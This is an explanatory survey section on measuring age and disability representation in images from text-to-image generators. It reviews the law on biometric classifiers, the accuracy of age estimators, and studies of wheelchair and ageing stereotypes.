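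### The objection to inferring identity from appearance

Some critics would reject such classifiers even if they made no mistakes. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov trace the history of physiognomy, the pseudoscientific belief that a person's face reveals their character. They follow it up to two machine-learning papers that claimed to predict criminality from faces, and explain why such models are deeply flawed. Researchers at the AI Now Institute similarly object to software that supposedly reveals what type of person someone is, because they consider its scientific basis highly questionable and its history of discriminatory use well documented.

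*Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (Stark and Hutson, 2022) defines its subject as software that infers a person's body composition, protected class status, character or capabilities, or that creates hierarchies of them. "Protected class" is the American legal term for groups that discrimination law protects, such as religious groups and disabled people. A classifier for body size, religion or disability could therefore fall under the definition. Stark and Hutson call for rejecting the practice categorically, however accurate the software is. They want lawmakers to declare it unfair and deceptive in itself, prohibit it through biometric privacy laws and ban it in places open to the public.

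Much of this argument concerns harm to the person being classified. It still matters for generated images, which show no real person, because a program that sorts generated faces by religion will sort photographs of real people just as easily, and an auditor who publishes it can't control who runs it. That is a good reason not to build a program that claims to detect religion from a face, especially as the audit gains nothing from it. The case against a headscarf detector is weaker because it detects only what any passer-by can see, though the police could still attach one to a street camera.

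In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the face-analysis functions that inferred emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had until June 30, 2023. Hill (2022) reports in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* that activists and academics had warned for years that such software could be biased, unreliable or invasive. On emotions, Microsoft cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition and the fact that the link between expression and feeling doesn't hold across regions and groups. Another reason it gave was that customers could misuse predictions of sensitive attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or deny them services.

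The withdrawal explains little of what audits leave out. Of the four attributes that audits tend to omit, Microsoft's list included age but not religion, disability or body size. It also included gender, which auditors still measure with free programs such as DeepFace.

Microsoft continued, however, to use the withdrawn functions in Seeing AI, an app that describes objects for people with visual impairments (Fortune, 2022). It also kept glasses detection available to all customers. An audit of generated people would be another controlled use with a public benefit, but the announcement made no exception for audits.

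### The cost of not measuring

Refusing to classify people also limits an audit, because nobody can show that a generator leaves a group out without counting that group. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed people who work on algorithmic fairness and found that many lacked the demographic data they felt they needed to detect bias. The paper leaves open when, and even whether, anyone should collect such data, partly because of doubts about consent and about companies that guess people's identities.

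The conflict is milder for generated images because the auditor doesn't need anyone's consent. Human coders can count headscarves or wheelchairs without building a classifier that others could run on real people. But if the auditor publishes the labels for each image, others could use them to train one. To avoid this, the auditor can publish the counts and the codebook and share individual labels only on request, although that makes the result harder to check.

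### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some of these classifiers. The ban covers systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by race, religion or philosophical outlook, political views, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, break it into five conditions that must all hold:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
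2. It is a biometric categorisation system.
3. It categorises individual people.
4. It does so on the basis of their biometric data.
5. Its aim is to infer one of the listed characteristics.

The ban covers religion and race, but not age, disability or body size. Auditors still measure race routinely, so the ban can't be why audits cover some attributes and not others.

The guidelines give inferring religion from faces or tattoos, which has no sound basis, as an example of a prohibited system. They exclude sorting by visible markers such as clothes or accessories, "such as scarfs or crosses". Other law may still apply to photographs of real people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that, under EU data protection law, an inference about a sensitive characteristic can itself count as sensitive data. Counting headscarves to work out how many people in a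 crowd are Muslim could fall under that rule.

The third condition seems to cover an audit even though the audit reports shares for a whole set of images, because the program labels each person before anyone adds up the totals. The Commission's guidelines support this reading by listing "attribute estimation", software that counts people by traits such as age, gender or ethnicity, as an example of individual categorisation. The Future of Privacy Forum, however, appears to place it among the group-level uses that fall outside the ban.

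Systems that the ban doesn't cover can still count as high-risk, which brings further legal requirements. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May 2026. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft does not treat systems that assign age or gender from biometric data as high-risk. Another firm, Osborne Clarke, reports that the high-risk category includes systems that sort people by health attributes inferred from biometric data. That would probably cover many disability classifiers.

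### Whether the law reaches people who do not exist

Under the definitions that accompany the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, biometric data are personal data about the physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics of a natural person, a human being. Personal data relate to someone identified or identifiable. A generated gardener is neither a human being nor identifiable, so the ban probably does not cover a label on the gardener's picture, even if the label names a faith.

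The guidelines don't discuss this case under the ban on categorisation. Under the separate ban on collecting faces in bulk for recognition databases, they exempt systems that collect faces to build models that generate "fictitious persons", because such systems don't lead to the recognition of real people. This reasoning supports the conclusion but doesn't settle it, because it concerns recognition rather than categorisation.

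Real people can still enter an audit. A prompt may name a celebrity, or a generator may reproduce a photograph from its training data almost exactly. More often, the auditor will need photographs of real people to measure a classifier's sensitivity and specificity, or will want to know who appears in the training data. The ban makes an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired image sets. According to the Commission's guidelines, developers may need such labels to ensure that their data represent all groups equally. Another provision, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes from the Act systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university's classifier could qualify, but one that a company sells could not.

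An auditor who has permission to label a set of images may still lack a legal basis for handling the sensitive data involved. The AI Act originally gave a legal basis for using such data to detect bias only to providers of high-risk systems, and image generators are not normally high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, replaced that provision with Article 4a, which covers providers and deployers of other AI systems and models too, where the bias could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary, and the final text requires this.

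If a developer asks 200 disabled people for photographs to test a classifier, Article 4a requires it to restrict access to them, protect them with measures such as pseudonyms, record why it needs them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The developer also may not pass them to other parties, which would prevent it from publishing them as a benchmark and probably from sending them to another company's vision-language model for labelling. Explicit consent offers a separate route under data protection law, and a developer that wants to share its test set would do better to ask for it.

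Article 4a also requires that no other data, including synthetic data, would be enough. Pictures from an image generator are synthetic data, so a developer that can find the gap by labelling its own generator's output has no basis in Article 4a for using real people's sensitive data to find it. The article does not, however, require developers of ordinary image generators to look for the gap.

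## Age

Of the four attributes that audits tend to omit, age is the easiest to measure with software. Most faces show some sign of it, the EU's ban on biometric categorisation doesn't cover it, and several free programs can estimate it. But these programs only measure how old a face looks, not how the image portrays an older person, such as whether a gardener is digging or watching from a bench.

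### Age bands and age estimators

A band classifier assigns each face to an age range. FairFace, which Kärkkäinen and Joo released in 2021, is often used in audits and has nine bands, from 0–2 to 70 and over. An age estimator returns a single age, such as 64, so the auditor can choose the bands afterwards. DeepFace, the program Gupta and Brown used for gender, also estimates age as a number.

FairFace gives everyone who looks 70 or over the same label. A generator whose oldest people all look 72 therefore scores the same as one whose oldest people range from 70 to 95, and an audit using FairFace can't show that people over 80 are missing. Some auditors merge FairFace's age bands further. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) applied FairFace to 56,000 generated faces but reported only five bands, the oldest of which was 60 and over.

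Studies also differ on where old age begins. In *FairImagen* (2025), which describes a method for reducing bias, "elderly" starts at about 56. Someone who looks 58 would be elderly by that definition but middle-aged in the audit by Wei and colleagues, so readers can't directly compare the two studies' percentages.

Wei and colleagues tested FairFace on photographs of people of known age. It classified age group correctly for 73% of them, compared with 97% for gender and 90% for race. On a dataset without children or adolescents, its accuracy for age was 86%. CLIP did much worse, barely beating random guessing when Luo and colleagues tested it on three age bands.

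FairFace mostly misclassified faces into a neighbouring age band, and Wei and colleagues found that these errors tended to cancel out in the totals. They cancel only if neighbouring bands are about the same size. Suppose 90% of the people a generator draws look 20 to 39, 9% look 40 to 59 and 1% look 60 or over, and a classifier moves 10% of each band into each neighbouring one. The top band loses 0.1 percentage points and gains 0.9 from the band below, so its measured share is 1.8% instead of 1%, an overestimate of a small group like the one in the wheelchair example.

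A classifier that systematically mistook older faces for younger ones would have the opposite effect. To check for this, Wei and colleagues generated faces with the word "old" in the prompt, and FairFace recognised them comparatively well. But these faces probably look unmistakably old, so the check is weaker evidence of how FairFace would classify a 62-year-old with few wrinkles.

### How accurately generators draw a requested age

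*Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?* (Novikov, Vranka and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people in generated portraits look the age requested in the prompt. The researchers ran 12,960 selfie prompts, covering 212 nationalities, men and women, and 30 ages from 10 to 78, through three generators. They estimated the ages of the resulting faces with MiVOLO, which is public, and JAM, their own commercial product. The table gives the mean absolute error based on JAM's estimates, which is the average difference in years, in either direction, between the requested and estimated ages.

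| Generator | All ages | By requested age |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 4.68 | 4.80 at 10–19; 5.55 to 5.80 at 40–59; 3.67 at 70–79 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.58 | 1.92 at 10–19; about 4.2 to 4.4 at 30–49; worse from 50 |
| SDXL Epic Realism | 3.52 | 2.20 to 4.69 at 10–49; 7.69 at 70–79 |

When Flux was asked for people in their seventies, they looked no older at 78 than at 70, and the correlation between requested and estimated age was only 0.02. Flux's average error was lowest in this band, but that doesn't show that it followed the prompt, because a generator that drew the same 74-year-old for every age from 70 to 78 would be off by only 2.2 years on average. Epic Realism had a much larger average error in this band, but its correlation was 0.50, so its faces did tend to look older when the prompt asked for an older person.

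The study treats the requested age as the truth, which mixes two sources of error:

estimated − requested = (apparent − requested) + (estimated − apparent)

Apparent age here means the age that human viewers would give a face. If a generator is asked for a 75-year-old and draws someone who looks 69, and the estimator puts that face at 66, the study records an error of nine years, though the generator caused only six. The researchers acknowledge that JAM is less accurate for older people than for those between 20 and 50. The number of large errors also depends on the estimator. JAM put roughly 5 to 8% of the faces from Flux and Stable Diffusion more than 11 years from the requested age, and MiVOLO put considerably more of the same faces that far off.

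The errors also differed by gender. According to JAM, Flux's men looked 2.18 years older than requested and its women 0.66 years older. Stable Diffusion's men looked 0.26 years younger than requested and its women 1.10 years younger. With both generators, women looked younger than men of the same requested age. Generators may smooth women's skin, or JAM may misjudge faces with make-up. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but human viewers could.

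### Black girls and apparent age

Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, tested image generators for adultification, the tendency to see Black girls as more mature than white girls of the same age. They generated images of Black and white girls aged 10, 14 and 18, using prompts that also included a word about attractiveness. A group of 192 US annotators estimated the girls' ages, with six estimates per image. The table shows how many years older the Black girls looked than the white girls. A dagger marks differences significant at the 5% level.

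| Requested age | Meta | Playground v2.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −1.2† | −0.4 |
| 14 | +1.2† | +0.8 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| 18 | +2.2† | +3.5† | +2.5† | −0.5 |

Three of the four generators made Black 18-year-olds look older than white ones. The evidence is weaker for younger girls. Only Meta's generator made Black girls look significantly older at 14, and none did at 10, where Stable Diffusion made them look younger. The prompt's wording about attractiveness may have made the girls look older, so the gaps might differ for an ordinary prompt such as "a 14-year-old girl at school".

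People tend to overestimate the ages of Black children, so the annotators could have caused some of the gap. Castleman and Korolova report high agreement between annotators, but annotators who share a bias would also agree. The results for FLUX are better evidence that the annotators didn't cause the whole gap, because their bias should have raised their age estimates for Black girls in every generator's images.

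Evidence on children in general is scarce. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) describes a prompt for an 11-year-old that produced a child who looked 14 to 16, but it relies on a few images. Castleman and Korolova couldn't include Google's Imagen in their study because it refused most prompts for pictures of minors.

### Who appears when the prompt gives no age

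In an early study in 2023, Naik and Nushi asked DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion for pictures of a "person". According to Microsoft's *Understanding social biases through the text-to-image generation lens*, over 80% of DALL-E 2's images showed children or adults who looked between 18 and 40. Wei and colleagues use population figures in which about 63% of the world's people are under 40. By that measure, DALL-E 2 underrepresented people over 40 by at least 17 percentage points.

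In *Age does matter*, Linares-Lanzman, Carbonell Mateo and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed breakdown for Midjourney 6.1. They paired each of 91 everyday activities with both "person" and "older person" and generated eight images per pairing, 1,456 in all. They used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to estimate the ages of the people shown.

| Apparent age | "Person" | "Older person" | World's adults |
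|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 16% | 0% | 21% |
| 25–34 | 69% | 0% | 20% |
| 35–44 | 9% | 0% | 18% |
| 45–54 | 2% | 0% | 15% |
| 55–64 | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| 65–79 | 5% | 73% | 11% |
| 80 and over | 0% | 26% | 3% |

The largest shortage is in middle age. People between 35 and 64 make up 46% of the world's adults but only 11% of the people Midjourney drew by default, a gap of −35 points. For people aged 65 and over, the gap is −9 points. An audit of old age alone would miss most of the distortion. Some of the distortion may come from the labeller, LLaVA, which labelled almost nobody as 55 to 64 with either prompt and may tend not to use that label.

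An earlier audit from the same group shows how much the baseline matters. *Latet anguis in herba* (Linares-Lanzman and Rosales, 2024) found that 2.5% of the people Midjourney drew by default looked 65 to 79, compared with 8% of the population. The later audit uses a population share of 11% for the same ages. The 8% figure appears to include children in the population, although the audit concerned pictures of adults. With the 11% baseline, the shortfall in the earlier audit would grow from 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

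Generators that anyone can download show a similar pattern. Wei and colleagues tested eight of them, four from Western and four from Chinese developers, with 1,000 neutral portraits each. The share of people who looked under 40 ranged from 78.5% to 100%. In six of the eight, people who looked 20 to 39 made up more than 80%. The people in portraits from one generator, SANA, looked even younger, and more than 60% of them were white girls who looked 10 to 19.

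*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial generators, GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, in the versions available in late January 2026. Each produced 1,600 images from four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". DeepFace's average age estimate was 31.7 for GPT Image and 26.5 for Gemini. Prompt wording changed the averages by less than five years.

Balestri doesn't give shares by age band, but the published statistics put a limit on them. A *t*-test compares two averages by dividing their difference by its standard error:

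*t* = difference / √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / *n*)

With a difference of 5.2 years, a *t* of 42.35 and 1,600 images per generator, the two variances *s*₁² and *s*₂² must add up to about 24. Cantelli's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far above its average. Even if OpenAI's generator accounted for all of that variance, the share of its people aged 60 or over could be at most

24 / (24 + (60 − 31.7)²) ≈ 0.03

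or about 3%. For Google's generator the limit is lower, because its average is further from 60. This applies to DeepFace's estimates, so the true share could be higher if DeepFace took many older faces for younger ones.

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) proposes a way to rewrite prompts so that the results are more balanced, and tests it on models including GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Before any rewriting, GPT-Image-1 was further from the target for age than for gender or race. The evidence for a young default is consistent from 2023 to early 2026, but none of these studies covers OpenAI's Images 2.6 or Google's Nano Banana 2.1, so they don't show whether the newest products have changed.

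### Older women

An audit that measures gender and age separately can fail to detect that a generator draws no older women. For example, if a generator draws 50 women and 50 men, and 20 of the 100 people look 60 or over, both totals may seem reasonable even if all 20 older people are men.

De Ninno, Melis and Belotti (2025) found something similar in *Designed to exclude?*. They asked ChatGPT-4o, which used DALL-E 3 at the time, for 108 pictures of everyday activities such as waiting for a bus or making a bank transfer. The prompts were in Italian and didn't specify gender. Of the 156 people shown, 140 looked young and 16 older. Fourteen of the older people were men, and the other two were women, neither of whom was the main character. Most of the "older" men looked to be in their forties or fifties, so the shortage of older people is even worse than these counts show.

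*The Digital Mirror* (2025) examined pictures of people in various occupations from two commercial generators, DALL-E 3 and Ideogram. Signs of ageing appeared in 29.8% of the images of men and 15.6% of the images of women. For Ideogram, the shares were over 44% and 19%, while DALL-E 3 produced only one woman with any sign of ageing. In pictures of people at work, this gap can make women appear to have less authority than men, because viewers may associate youth with inexperience.

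Some of this gap may depend on which signs of age the researchers counted. The older women in Ideogram's images almost never had grey hair and often wore make-up and jewellery. A coder who relied on grey hair would miss them, and an age estimator might too.

In the later Midjourney audit, 67% of the people drawn for "older person" were men, compared with about 44% of the world's population aged 65 and over. Linares-Lanzman and Rosales had found 70%. The default prompt produced a nearly even split between men and women in both audits, so the skew toward men appeared only when the prompt mentioned age.

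Race adds to the effect. In the later audit, LLaVA classified none of the 728 images of older people as showing a Black person, although 9% of the people drawn by default were Black. In the audit by Wei and colleagues, seven of the eight rarest combinations of gender, race and age involved people aged 60 or over, and each of the eight averaged less than 0.1% of the pictures.

### How generators depict older people on request

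Allen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Age bias in artificial intelligence (AI)*, compared Midjourney's pictures of an "old person" and a "young person". They used 19 keywords related to the social exclusion of older adults and collected 456 images. They analyzed the images with Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service, and found that the pictures of older people were darker and less sharp. The service detected glasses on 56% of the older people and 12% of the younger ones, and smiles on 16% of the older people and 6% of the younger ones.

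Allen and colleagues conclude that Midjourney associates older people with antiquity, irrelevance and dread, but also with warmth. The smiles could fit the association with warmth, but brightness and sharpness are weak evidence for the other three, since a dimly lit portrait may be flattering. Midjourney does seem to make darker pictures of older people. Linares-Lanzman and colleagues used ordinary activities in their prompts instead of keywords about exclusion, and their pictures of older people were still about 11% dimmer.

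Martens, Virgin and colleagues (2025), in *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, checked whether such depictions improve over time. They gave DALL-E 2 the same 31 prompts in late 2022 and in September 2023, and each round produced 164 images. They removed pictures without a recognisable expression, which left 153 from the first round and 147 from the second. Ten evaluators recorded perceived gender, race, social class and emotion.

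Little changed between the two years. White people outnumbered other groups about five to one in both, although the average number of people who looked Asian rose from 20 to 31. The article's discussion describes the older people's expressions as mostly negative, but its results show no significant difference between the numbers of positive, neutral and negative expressions in either year. Many of the prompts came from geriatric medicine, such as "frail older adult" and "dementia", so they don't show how DALL-E 2 depicted healthy older people.

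Martens and colleagues suggest that the technology isn't learning to produce more positive pictures, but a released generator doesn't learn from being available for a year. Its output changes when the developer updates the model or the instructions and filters around it. DALL-E 2 is no longer available, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

In *Biases in an artificial intelligence image-generator's depictions of healthy aging and Alzheimer's*, Osinga, Jintaganon and colleagues (2025) separated old age from illness. They generated 1,056 portraits, half with DALL-E 3 and half with Midjourney 6, using prompts for older people, people with dementia, and people of unspecified age. Four researchers coded the pictures without knowing which prompt or generator had produced them, and agreed in 82% of cases. They could still see who looked old, so the blinding worked better for dementia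 than for age.

Both DALL-E 3 and Midjourney gave negative expressions to people with dementia more often than to older people in general or people of unspecified age. For DALL-E 3, the figures were 34.2%, 4.7% and 3.1%. For Midjourney, they were 23.2%, 12.8% and 7.5%. The wording also seemed to matter. DALL-E 3 produced fewer negative expressions for "living with Alzheimer's Disease" than for "with dementia", although the researchers didn't test that difference statistically.

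For old age without illness, the studies disagree about emotion, as the table shows.

| Study | Generator | What was compared | Older people | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | Midjourney | Smiles detected by Rekognition | 16% | 6% |
| Osinga and colleagues | DALL-E 3 | Positive expressions, by human coders | 36.9% | 12.4% |
| Osinga and colleagues | Midjourney 6 | Negative expressions, by human coders | 12.8% | 7.5% |
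| Linares-Lanzman and colleagues | Midjourney 6.1 | Positive emotions, by LLaVA | 25% | 46% |
| Linares-Lanzman and colleagues | Midjourney 6.1 | "Smiling" in Midjourney's own descriptions | 134 times | 76 times |

The last two rows describe the same pictures but show differences in opposite directions. The difference in negative expressions for Midjourney 6 is small enough to be due to chance. These results don't support a general claim that generators make older people look unhappy. DALL-E 3 made them look happier than other people, which may also be a stereotype.

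Wei and colleagues named an emotion in their prompts and left age unspecified. Prompts for sad or fearful people produced more white, middle-aged men than the neutral prompt did, while prompts for happy people produced younger faces. When the researchers checked the FairFace classifier, its age errors were small and similar across emotions, which suggests that it was not mistaking frowns for wrinkles.

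Clothing and accessories differed more consistently. Midjourney's descriptions mentioned sweaters 130 times for older people and 46 times for people of unspecified age. Scarves came up 16 times for older people and never for the other group. Glasses came up 272 and 123 times, respectively, which agrees with Allen and colleagues' findings. Linares-Lanzman and colleagues interpret these items as signs of vulnerability and physical decline. This interpretation goes too far without a comparison with real older people, many of whom wear glasses. A difference between older and younger people in the pictures is evidence of a stereotype only if it is larger than the real difference, or if the pictures leave out the variety among older people.

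Linares-Lanzman and Rosales proposed the term "generative ageism" for the way generative AI reproduces and reinforces age stereotypes in text, images or video. They use it both for the shortage of older people in generated content and for how those people look, but an auditor still has to measure the two separately.

### Why a correct share can hide frailty

Suppose two generators each show 22 gardeners aged 60 or over in 100 pictures, the same share as in the example's imaginary workforce. In one generator's pictures, 18 of the 22 sit and watch while someone younger works, compared with only 3 in the other's. An audit with FairFace would find no gap between either generator and the workforce.

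FairFace crops each picture to the face before it assigns a label, which removes the bench, the spade and the younger helper. Using the whole picture wouldn't help, because FairFace can only output an age band. The audit measures how many people are old, but the stereotype lies in how many of the older people are passive. That share is 82% for one generator and 14% for the other, and more accurate age labels would not reveal the difference.

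To find differences in what generators show older and younger people doing, an auditor has to label each person's activity. The 728 neutral pictures in the later Midjourney audit contained only about 36 people who looked 65 or over, so an auditor would do better to prompt for older gardeners, for example, and compare them with younger gardeners doing the same task. Photographs of real older gardeners would show whether the generator exaggerates any remaining difference.

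Labels for posture can mislead. Osinga and colleagues recorded 88 sitting people among DALL-E 3's older adults and only 8 among people of unspecified age. But in every group, the coders marked each person as either sitting or impossible to judge. The counts therefore show how often the coders could make out a posture. They don't show whether DALL-E 3 depicts older people as sitting more or being less active. Full-length pictures of a named activity would avoid the problem.

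Counting medical equipment isn't enough either, because frailty can show in other ways. None of the 1,056 portraits contained a cane, a walker or a hearing aid, even when the prompt mentioned dementia, but close-up portraits leave little room for a walker. Linares-Lanzman and colleagues describe Midjourney's younger people as upright and busy, often seen from a distance, and its older people as slightly hunched and passive, in close-ups that emphasise their wrinkles. They didn't count these features, so the size of the difference is unknown.

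Generators often draw disabled people as old, so an audit that pools neutral prompts with prompts about disability could find enough older people even if the generator never shows an older person at work.

Developers who used an age classifier as a target could make the stereotype worse. The classifier may place a 65-year-old with dyed hair and few wrinkles in the 50–59 band, whereas a face with white hair and deep wrinkles is more likely to count as over 60. A developer who adjusted a generator until FairFace classified enough people as over 60 would therefore favour the faces that look oldest. Human viewers could help guard against this by estimating the ages of a sample, including people whom the classifier placed just below 60.

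## Disability in machine-scored audits

Software can estimate how old a generated face looks, but auditors have no comparable program for disability. To measure disability across thousands of pictures, they usually use identity prompts, which supply the label so that nobody has to identify a disability from the picture. For example, they ask a generator for "a blind person", treat each resulting picture as one of a blind person, and use a program to measure how these pictures differ from those made with other prompts.

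This method also avoids most false-alarm problems. If 95% of the pictures show a wheelchair, the wheelchair classifier from the earlier example would flag 86% of them all. That figure is too low, but it still correctly shows that the generator usually draws a wheelchair.

An audit that takes its disability labels from the prompts will mislabel any image that doesn't match its prompt. Ertman (2025), in *Disability Portrayals in Artificial Intelligence Text-to-Image Generation*, had DALL-E 3 make 50 pictures for each of four prompts. "Doctor with a disability" produced a disabled doctor 92% of the time. But when the prompt asked for a disabled doctor and a patient without a disability, DALL-E 3 often gave the disability to the patient instead. The doctor had no disability in 64% of these images, so labels taken from the prompt would be wrong for most of the doctors.

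### Which condition a generator draws for "disability"

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, tested the images generators produce when the prompt mentions disability but no particular condition. In July 2025 they ran four prompts through Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DALL-E 3. The generic prompt was "photo of a person with a disability". The other three described "a person with mobility impairment", "a blind person" and "a deaf person". Each generator made 100 images per prompt, for a total of 800.

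The researchers computed the cosine similarity between the images' CLIP vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. They compared each of the 100 generic images with each of the 100 images for a condition, which gave 10,000 comparisons per condition and generator. To see which condition the generic images resemble most, they used a relative score:

relative score = similarity to this condition − average similarity to the other two

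For SDXL and mobility impairment, the published averages give

0.9013 − (0.8081 + 0.8229) / 2 = 0.9013 − 0.8155 = 0.086

The table shows the same calculation for all three conditions.

| Condition | SDXL: similarity | SDXL: relative score | DALL-E 3: similarity | DALL-E 3: relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility impairment | 0.9013 | +0.086 | 0.8435 | +0.047 |
| Blindness | 0.8081 | −0.054 | 0.8003 | −0.018 |
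| Deafness | 0.8229 | −0.032 | 0.7935 | −0.028 |

Both generators' pictures of "a person with a disability" look most like their pictures of people with mobility impairments. Tian and colleagues also describe blindness and deafness as underrepresented, but this isn't a separate finding. The three relative scores always add up to zero, so when one condition has a positive score, at least one of the others must have a negative score.

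DALL-E 3's lead is about half as large as SDXL's. Its pictures also vary more, which tends to lower all its similarities and could shrink the lead without any change in which disabilities it draws. But its lead is smaller even relative to that variation, at about 1.0 standard deviations of the mobility similarities, compared with 2.8 for SDXL.

An average could come from a mixture, for example if most pictures showed a wheelchair and the rest showed white canes. Tian and colleagues report effect sizes for the scores of individual generic pictures, on a scale where 1 would mean that every score for mobility was higher than every score for the other condition. SDXL reached 0.99 against blindness and 0.96 against deafness, so nearly all its pictures lean towards mobility impairment. DALL-E 3 reached 0.83 and 0.87, so some of its pictures may show other conditions.

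The similarity score is only indirect evidence of wheelchairs, because CLIP's vectors also record lighting, colours and backgrounds, as the researchers acknowledge. Two sets of pictures showing similar rooms would therefore score higher. The wording of the prompts may also contribute to the lead. "A person with a disability" has the same form as "a person with mobility impairment", while the other two prompts say "a blind person" and "a deaf person". Adding "a person with blindness" would show how much this matters. The lead is probably too large for wording to explain fully, especially as other studies found the wheelchairs directly.

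### Counting wheelchairs

In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated 100 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then used an object detector, a program that names and locates the objects in a picture, to compute the share of images containing each object. For "a person with a disability", the detector found a wheelchair in nearly 100% of the images.

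The detector didn't need a list of disabilities, so it also picked up objects nobody had thought to look for. Pictures of people with "a limb difference" often showed shorts, apparently to make the limb visible, and sometimes branch-like sticks that may have represented crutches. People with "a chronic illness" often lay in hospital beds with their faces covered. These results depend on what the detector can recognise, and Abdel Magid and colleagues warn that its errors and biases affect the counts.

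Tian and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which four generators disproportionately drew disabled people as elderly, sad and using wheelchairs. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, van Kolfschooten and Pilottin (2024) asked Midjourney and ChatGPT for "a physically challenged patient consulting a doctor" and got only men in wheelchairs. They requested just four pictures at a time, and ChatGPT supplied only one in December 2023 and refused the prompt in April 2024. Video generators may have the same default. Futurism reported that when WIRED tested OpenAI's Sora, since discontinued, in 2025, every prompt for "a disabled person" produced wheelchair users who stayed in place.

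Ertman's results for DALL-E 3 fit this pattern less well. The prompt "person with a disability" produced "a wide diversity of disabilities", whereas Tian and colleagues conclude that DALL-E 3 mostly drew people with mobility impairments. They could both be right if mobility impairments were the largest group among many. The setting also mattered. When Ertman asked for a patient with a disability, 70% of the pictures showed a physical disability, as did 94% of the pictures of disabled doctors. Testing the bare prompt can therefore make a generator's pictures look more varied than they are when someone asks for a disabled person in a particular role.

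### How INCLUDE-BENCH works

In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) systematically tested settings and activities. Their benchmark, INCLUDE-BENCH, covers 17 generators. Fifteen are openly available, and the other two are Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini. Both companies have since released newer models.

The benchmark's 352 prompts form sets of eight. In each set, one prompt mentions no impairment and the other seven describe the person as disabled, impaired, mobility impaired, blind, deaf, deafblind or mute.

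| What the prompt adds | Example | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Photo of a disabled person" | 8 |
| Gender, age or race | "Photo of a disabled woman" | 96 |
| A setting | "Photo of a disabled person at a museum" | 96 |
| An activity | "Photo of a disabled person reading a book" | 152 |

Each generator made 20 images per prompt, or 7,040 in total, and the 17 generators together made 119,680. The prompts in a set are the same except for words such as "disabled", so the researchers can compare images for "a person reading a book" with images for "a disabled person reading a book" and attribute a consistent difference to that word.

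Before measuring anything, they used a program to find the people in each image and cropped the image to the largest person. They discarded 108 images in which the program found nobody. Cropping keeps a background such as a museum or kitchen from dominating the comparison. In a picture of two people, however, the larger person may not be the disabled one, as with Ertman's doctors and patients.

### Clusters of similar pictures

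The researchers next sorted the cropped images into ten clusters with k-means, which groups vectors that lie close together. The method uses no labels, so nobody has to decide beforehand what a stereotype looks like. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, then captioned every image, and the researchers described each cluster by the most common words in its captions. The table shows five of the ten clusters. Its last two columns give CLIP's measure of how well the images match a prompt that names the disability, and the Vendi score, which measures diversity.

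| Share of all images | Most common prompts | Common caption words | CLIP match | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | Mobility impaired (47%), disabled (43%) | wheelchair, man, elderly, neutral | 0.24 | 1.96 |
| 10.4% | Mobility impaired (43%), disabled (38%) | wheelchair, woman, elderly, smiling | 0.22 | 1.96 |
| 13.6% | Blind (32%), deafblind (22%) | man, neutral, dark, blindfold | 0.20 | 2.69 |
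| 14.8% | No impairment (26%), deaf (23%) | dark, man, young | 0.19 | 2.85 |
| 5.7% | No impairment (19%), deaf (16%), deafblind (16%) | man, young, glasses | 0.16 | 2.05 |

These figures also show how often each prompt led to the wheelchair clusters. Each of the eight descriptions accounts for one eighth of the images, or 12.5%. For "disabled", the share of images in the two wheelchair clusters is

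(12.1 × 0.43 + 10.4 × 0.38) / 12.5 = 0.73

or 73%. For "mobility impaired" it is 81%, so the generators treat the two descriptions as nearly the same. For "impaired" it is only about 15%. The wheelchair default seems to belong to the word "disabled" more than to the general idea of an impairment, and an audit that used only one of these words would give a misleading picture of the other.

The 73% is approximate, because the clusters may include people without wheelchairs and miss some people who have them. Abdel Magid and colleagues found nearly 100%, but they used one older generator and a prompt without a setting. Most INCLUDE-BENCH prompts name a setting or an activity, so the two figures don't conflict.

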